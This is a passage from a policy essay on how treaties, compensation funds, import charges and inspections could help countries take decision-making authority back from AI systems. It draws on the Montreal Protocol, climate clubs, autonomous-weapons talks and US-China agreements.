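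Suppose that an outside fund pays any country that withdraws alone. Such a country gets −9, compared with −5 if it keeps its system, so a payment above 4 makes withdrawal worthwhile even if the neighbour never follows. But the neighbour has no reason to follow, because it gets +1 by keeping its system and −2 by withdrawing. With a payment of 4.5, one country would probably withdraw and the other would take its ships.

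The result changes if the neighbour has to make the payment itself. The neighbour then gets −3.5 if it alone keeps its system, and each country does better by withdrawing, whatever the other does.

| What happens | No treaty | Charge of 4 on a country that keeps its system alone | Fund pays 4.5 to a country that withdraws alone | Neighbour pays that 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their systems | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
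| Both withdraw | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| It withdraws alone | −9 | −9 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| It keeps its system alone | +1 | −3 | +1 | −3.5 |
| What each country does | Keeps its system | Copies its neighbour | Does the opposite of its neighbour | Withdraws |

Two identical countries should both be glad to accept the arrangement in the last column, since it takes them from −5 to −2. But a country that owes 4.5 can refuse to pay. A charge on imports is easier to collect because the goods have to pass through the customs of the country that is owed the money, but that country's own buyers then bear part of the charge in higher prices.

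An import charge could protect a country that withdraws alone, but mainly in its home market. The pump maker's pumps cost 100 to make without AI, and foreign ones sell at 90. If the government charges 20 on every imported pump, the home price rises to 110 and the maker earns 10 on each pump it sells at home. Home buyers pay what they would pay if every country had withdrawn. Customers abroad can still buy pumps for 90, so the maker loses its exports. The charge therefore helps a country whose firms sell mostly at home much more than one whose firms depend on exports.

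World Trade Organization rules already let a country restrict imports for a few years when an unforeseen surge seriously injures one of its industries, and they often bar exporting countries from retaliating for the first three years. A government that caused the injury by withdrawing authority from AI would probably not qualify, so members would have to write a new rule for this case.

### Who would pay in a world of many countries

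In the eleven-country example from the discussion of collective action, the penalty, gain and spillover vary with how many countries have withdrawn. If one country withdraws, it needs a payment of 4. The other ten together gain 5 from picking up its ships and 1 from being a little safer from its mistakes. They could cover the payment at 0.4 each and still gain 2 overall, so the countries that keep their systems are the natural payers.

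The bill grows quickly as more countries withdraw, because more of them need the payment and fewer are left to make it.

| Countries that withdraw | Payment each needs | Cost to each country that keeps its system | Result for each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −4.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | −5.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.2 | −5.6 |

If no country withdraws, each gets −5. Once five have withdrawn, the remaining six gain nothing by paying, and once six have, the payers are worse off than before the scheme began. The scheme can fund withdrawal for a few countries but not for half of them. Funding even one withdrawal depends on that country's rivals gaining from it. If most of the lost cargo is never shipped and the rivals gain only 1, they would have to cover half the payment themselves.

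Each of the ten would also prefer that the other nine paid, which is Olson's problem again. They could avoid this by agreeing to contribute before anyone knows which country will need the money, as people do when they buy insurance. But insurance works badly when everyone claims at once. If all eleven customs offices used the same company's software and it failed badly, they would all want to withdraw in the same month, and a joint pact would serve them better than a fund.

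A charge becomes more effective as more countries withdraw, because more of them levy it. Suppose a country that had not withdrawn would pay 4 if all ten others had, and 2 if five had. It would then do better to withdraw once more than eight of the others had, the same tipping point as when the rival's gain was 1. If the full charge were 7, the tipping point would fall to more than five. Seven countries that withdrew together would then each get −4.8, slightly better than before, and none of them would gain by leaving. The other four would have a reason to withdraw too.

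### How the ozone treaty recruited its members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, combined a penalty, a fund and a minimum number of members. It took effect only after it had been ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. So no government had to cut its consumption while most of its competitors carried on. A similar threshold for withdrawal from AI would protect against the −9. The seven countries in the example could sign at different times, and the duty to withdraw would begin when the seventh ratified.

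The protocol also barred its members from importing the chemicals, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from countries outside it. Poorer countries wanted help, so in 1990 members agreed to create a fund that pays their extra costs of switching to substitutes. Rich countries contribute to it according to a United Nations scale. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the UN has since ratified the treaty, and the fund has approved more than $4 billion for projects.

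The part of the design most relevant to AI failed. Manufacturers used the same chemicals to clean circuit boards, which contained no trace of them afterwards. The members considered banning imports of such goods from countries outside the treaty, but concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Customs officers would have the same difficulty telling whether an AI system had scheduled a pump's production.

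Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than it looks. Cass Sunstein's "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) reports official American estimates that the United States would have gained about $1.36 trillion by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. In the game's terms, *h* − *d* for the United States was far above any penalty, so the largest member would have withdrawn without a treaty. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which lowered the direct cost each year, whereas the direct cost of withdrawal from AI probably rises.

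### Treaties that hold themselves together

The economist Scott Barrett explained why successes like this one are rare. No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) he asked which treaties would last without one. In a *self-enforcing* treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties tend to attract only a few countries when cooperation would bring large gains, and many only when it adds little to what countries would do anyway.

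Without a charge, the group of seven would fall apart because any member would gain by leaving. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that successful treaties change these incentives, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. They also need threats that members would carry out. If a charge on a neighbour's ships hurts the country imposing it more than it hurts the neighbour, the neighbour will expect that country to drop it.

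In "Climate Clubs" (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Club members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a club without tariffs collapsed, while tariffs of a few per cent held a large group together as long as the carbon price was moderate. High carbon prices were much harder to sustain.

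Nordhaus chose a uniform tariff for his climate club partly because nobody can easily calculate the emissions behind each imported product. A club for withdrawal from AI would have the same reason to choose one, since its customs officers would need to know only which country a pump came from, not whether AI scheduled its production. The drawback is that a pump maker that used no AI would still pay the tariff if its government kept AI in charge of benefit claims. Nordhaus acknowledged that his club would need changes to trade law. It would also need members with large markets, because a small country's tariff does an exporter little harm.

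For an army, the closest equivalent of a protection scheme is an alliance, since trade penalties or a fund would do little to help. Japan and South Korea have gone without nuclear weapons partly because the United States has promised to defend them, but the assurances Ukraine received in 1994 did not prevent an invasion. A country that put officers back in charge of strikes could ask an ally to make up for the lost speed. But if the ally did so with its own automated weapons, AI would still be choosing targets on that country's behalf.

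### How anyone could tell

All these arrangements depend on knowing whether a country has withdrawn authority from AI. Arms control usually deals with objects that inspectors can count. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile they chose, though the visits stopped in 2020. Limits on AI development also involve objects that can be counted, because training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, in buildings that draw as much power as a city.

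A decision leaves much less evidence to count. An official who reads a file and reaches her own conclusion signs the same form as one who copies the software's proposal. The software can run on an ordinary computer or in another country.

An inspector could still learn a lot from staffing. The tax office in the earlier example needed 500 officers to make all its decisions by hand. If it employs 60, they can make only about 12 per cent of the decisions that way. Finding 500 officers would be weaker evidence, since they might all be approving the software's recommendations. The inspector could check how long they spend on each file, or add cases where the software's recommendation is plainly wrong and count how many the officers catch. She could also have the software switched off without warning and see whether the work continues.

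A government that wanted to cheat could prepare for most of these tests, for example by telling staff to slow down. The history of oil pollution suggests that inspecting equipment would work better. Early treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and captains often ignored them. A later treaty required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so they had less oily water to dump. Ronald Mitchell found in "Regime Design Matters" (1994) that almost all owners complied, because an inspector in port could see whether the tanks were there.

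A treaty on withdrawal could likewise require governments to maintain fallback capacity by keeping a minimum number of trained officers and having them work without the system on one day at regular intervals. An inspector can check both. A government might still let software make decisions on the other days, but it would gain much less from doing so because it would already be paying the officers.

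Armies are harder to inspect. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks. The same drone may be able to fly with or without a person approving its targets, depending on a software setting. Inspectors who watched officers at work would also learn what those officers planned to hit. In war, an enemy might infer that nobody checked a target if officers need four minutes to check and shells arrive after one, but by then it is too late for an inspector to help.

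A country could also put an AI system back in charge in an afternoon, whereas it would need months or years to rebuild missiles it had destroyed. This matters more for armies than for ports. An army could do great damage in a few weeks of secret cheating, but a port would win little business in that time because shipping lines are slow to switch ports.

Inspecting offices has a political advantage, since an inspector checking who clears goods in Shanghai would not need to see inside any model. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential models and training methods, and that this helps to block enforceable agreements on AI.

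### What existing proposals would reach

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the plan closest to Nordhaus's club. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they oversee civilian AI. Participating countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling specialised chips to that country. International bodies already check national aviation regulators in much this way.

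The organisation's standards cover the safety of AI systems, so a country could earn a certificate while software ran all its customs offices, provided the country supervised the software well. The organisation could in principle add standards on fallback capacity and on who may switch a system off, which would make certificates a way of protecting withdrawal. But the rule on supply chains would run into the problem of the circuit boards, and the plan leaves out military AI, where rivalry is most dangerous.

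*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI and monitor large groups of chips. This is the strictest form of pacing, but it would not require withdrawal from existing systems, so a ministry that had handed its tenders to one could leave them there. The treaty might still help indirectly, because a country that had gone back to human decisions would fall behind more slowly if its rivals' AI stopped improving.

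The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers how governments use the technology. It requires each party to consider whether to ban uses it thinks incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each country decides this for itself, and the convention offers nothing to a country that bans a use its competitors keep. It also excludes national defence.

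Talks on autonomous weapons come closest to limiting authority that states have begun to hand over to AI. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a call by 163 states to negotiate. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had wanted a one-year mandate, to act before such weapons became entrenched in military practice.

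Human Rights Watch blames the long stalemate largely on states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress. Under such a rule, the least willing country can delay all the others. A threshold like Montreal's avoids this by letting willing countries start once there are enough of them.

States that lose patience with negotiations in one forum can move to another. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did so in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty, which took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. But after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided to leave: Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined. A treaty on AI weapons that left out the most dangerous military powers would probably hold in countries far from them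 but come under pressure in neighboring ones.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A timely alert could limit the harm that spills over from abroad, but it would not reduce the competitive penalty for withdrawal.

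According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent gave CNBC two versions of their agreement on military AI, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The wider version required human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the narrower one required only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A single strike on a rocket launcher is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so under the narrower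 version an army could remove its officers from thousands of small strikes and still comply.

According to VOA, the American state broadcaster, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a more general idea than Bessent's. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Two years earlier, the White House had published an account of a meeting between President Joe Biden and Xi, which recorded that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but there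 is no agreed text to hold either side to.

It may also require no withdrawal. If neither army has yet let AI launch a major operation, both have only promised not to start doing so. Such a promise is still useful, because restraint is much easier before an army has reorganised itself around the software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments defined which decisions had to stay with people. He said the Chinese army wanted AI in order to act faster than its adversaries.

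Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI development, which is a separate question from withdrawal. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, Trump played the idea down and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering" and called for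 open and inclusive development. The ministry did not explicitly refuse to slow down, but it offered nothing. The state-run Global Times dismissed the call for a slower pace as a plan to contain China.

China has some reason to be suspicious, because Washington keeps tightening its limits on chip sales while asking for cooperation. Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like under those conditions. An agreement on whether people or AI make decisions might avoid this dispute, because neither country needs the other's chips to keep officers in its command posts.

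Chatham House thinks that durable rules on AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing becomes politically harder than coordinating. That could be too late for withdrawal, because by then the losses from withdrawal itself might outweigh the benefits, even under a joint pact.

### Objections

A right that a people can use only when other governments agree may no longer be that people's right. Locke did not make a people's right to reclaim its power depend on its neighbours. If a country's voters want human customs officers back and a treaty makes them wait for six other parliaments to agree, those parliaments are making the decision.

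However, a treaty need not take away a country's legal right to withdraw alone. The country could still do so on the day its voters chose, at the same cost as before, and the treaty would add a cheaper way to withdraw. Someone who can leave Olsaretti's desert city only when a convoy is going has less control over her life than someone with her own car, but far more than someone with neither a convoy nor a car. The objection is still a reason not to rely on a joint pact alone, because a country whose neighbours refuse to sign gains nothing from it. A protection scheme preserves the right better, since the other countries consent years in advance and cannot withhold their consent when a country decides to act. But the scheme runs out of money if too many countries use it.

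A joint pact can also pressure a country to give up AI systems its people like. If those systems harm nobody abroad, neighbouring countries have a weak claim to punish it for clearing ships quickly. They have a better claim to protect their own choice to withdraw authority from AI, which suggests an import charge no larger than the advantage it offsets, like the 20 on each imported pump.

An international body that certifies countries and authorises charges would itself hold delegated authority, and its members should be able to take that authority back. Most treaties let a country leave after giving notice, and a sunset date could end the body's powers unless members renewed them. But a legal right to leave may be hard to use in practice. Britain had a clear right to leave the European Union from 2009, yet leaving took three and a half years of political turmoil after the 2016 referendum.

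The larger the charge, the harder it would be to leave. With a charge of 3.5, a country that left the two-country pact would get −2.5 instead of −2, so it could not profit by leaving but could leave on principle with little loss. With a charge of 20, it would get −19, and the treaty would trap its members much as competition had. The charge should therefore be only slightly above the level at which free-riding stops being profitable. The body should also avoid running its inspections with AI that its members could not replace.

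Rivals may sign and then cheat. Whether this ruins an agreement depends on how often inspectors catch cheats and how severely those caught are punished. If an inspector has an even chance of discovering a hidden customs system, the penalty has to exceed 6 to outweigh a gain of 3. The treaty can still set a low penalty for leaving openly. But a penalty can't deter a government that expects to win a war before anyone inspects it. A treaty on strikes against rocket launchers is therefore useful mainly if each army could survive being cheated for a while, as the United States did with biological weapons.

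Large markets may not need an agreement. The United States sells most of its output at home and could require foreign companies to follow its rules there. American companies' lead in AI might also be large enough to absorb a temporary slowdown in development, though not withdrawal. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate the industry at home.

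A large country still has reason to sign, because an agreement could end the harm that spills over from its neighbours' systems and remove any competitive disadvantage that remains. Smaller countries need large ones to join more than large ones need them to, and many fear losing access to American or Chinese technology.

Some agreements could work without the great powers. Two ports that compete for the same ships, for example, need only agree with each other, and perhaps with a third port nearby.
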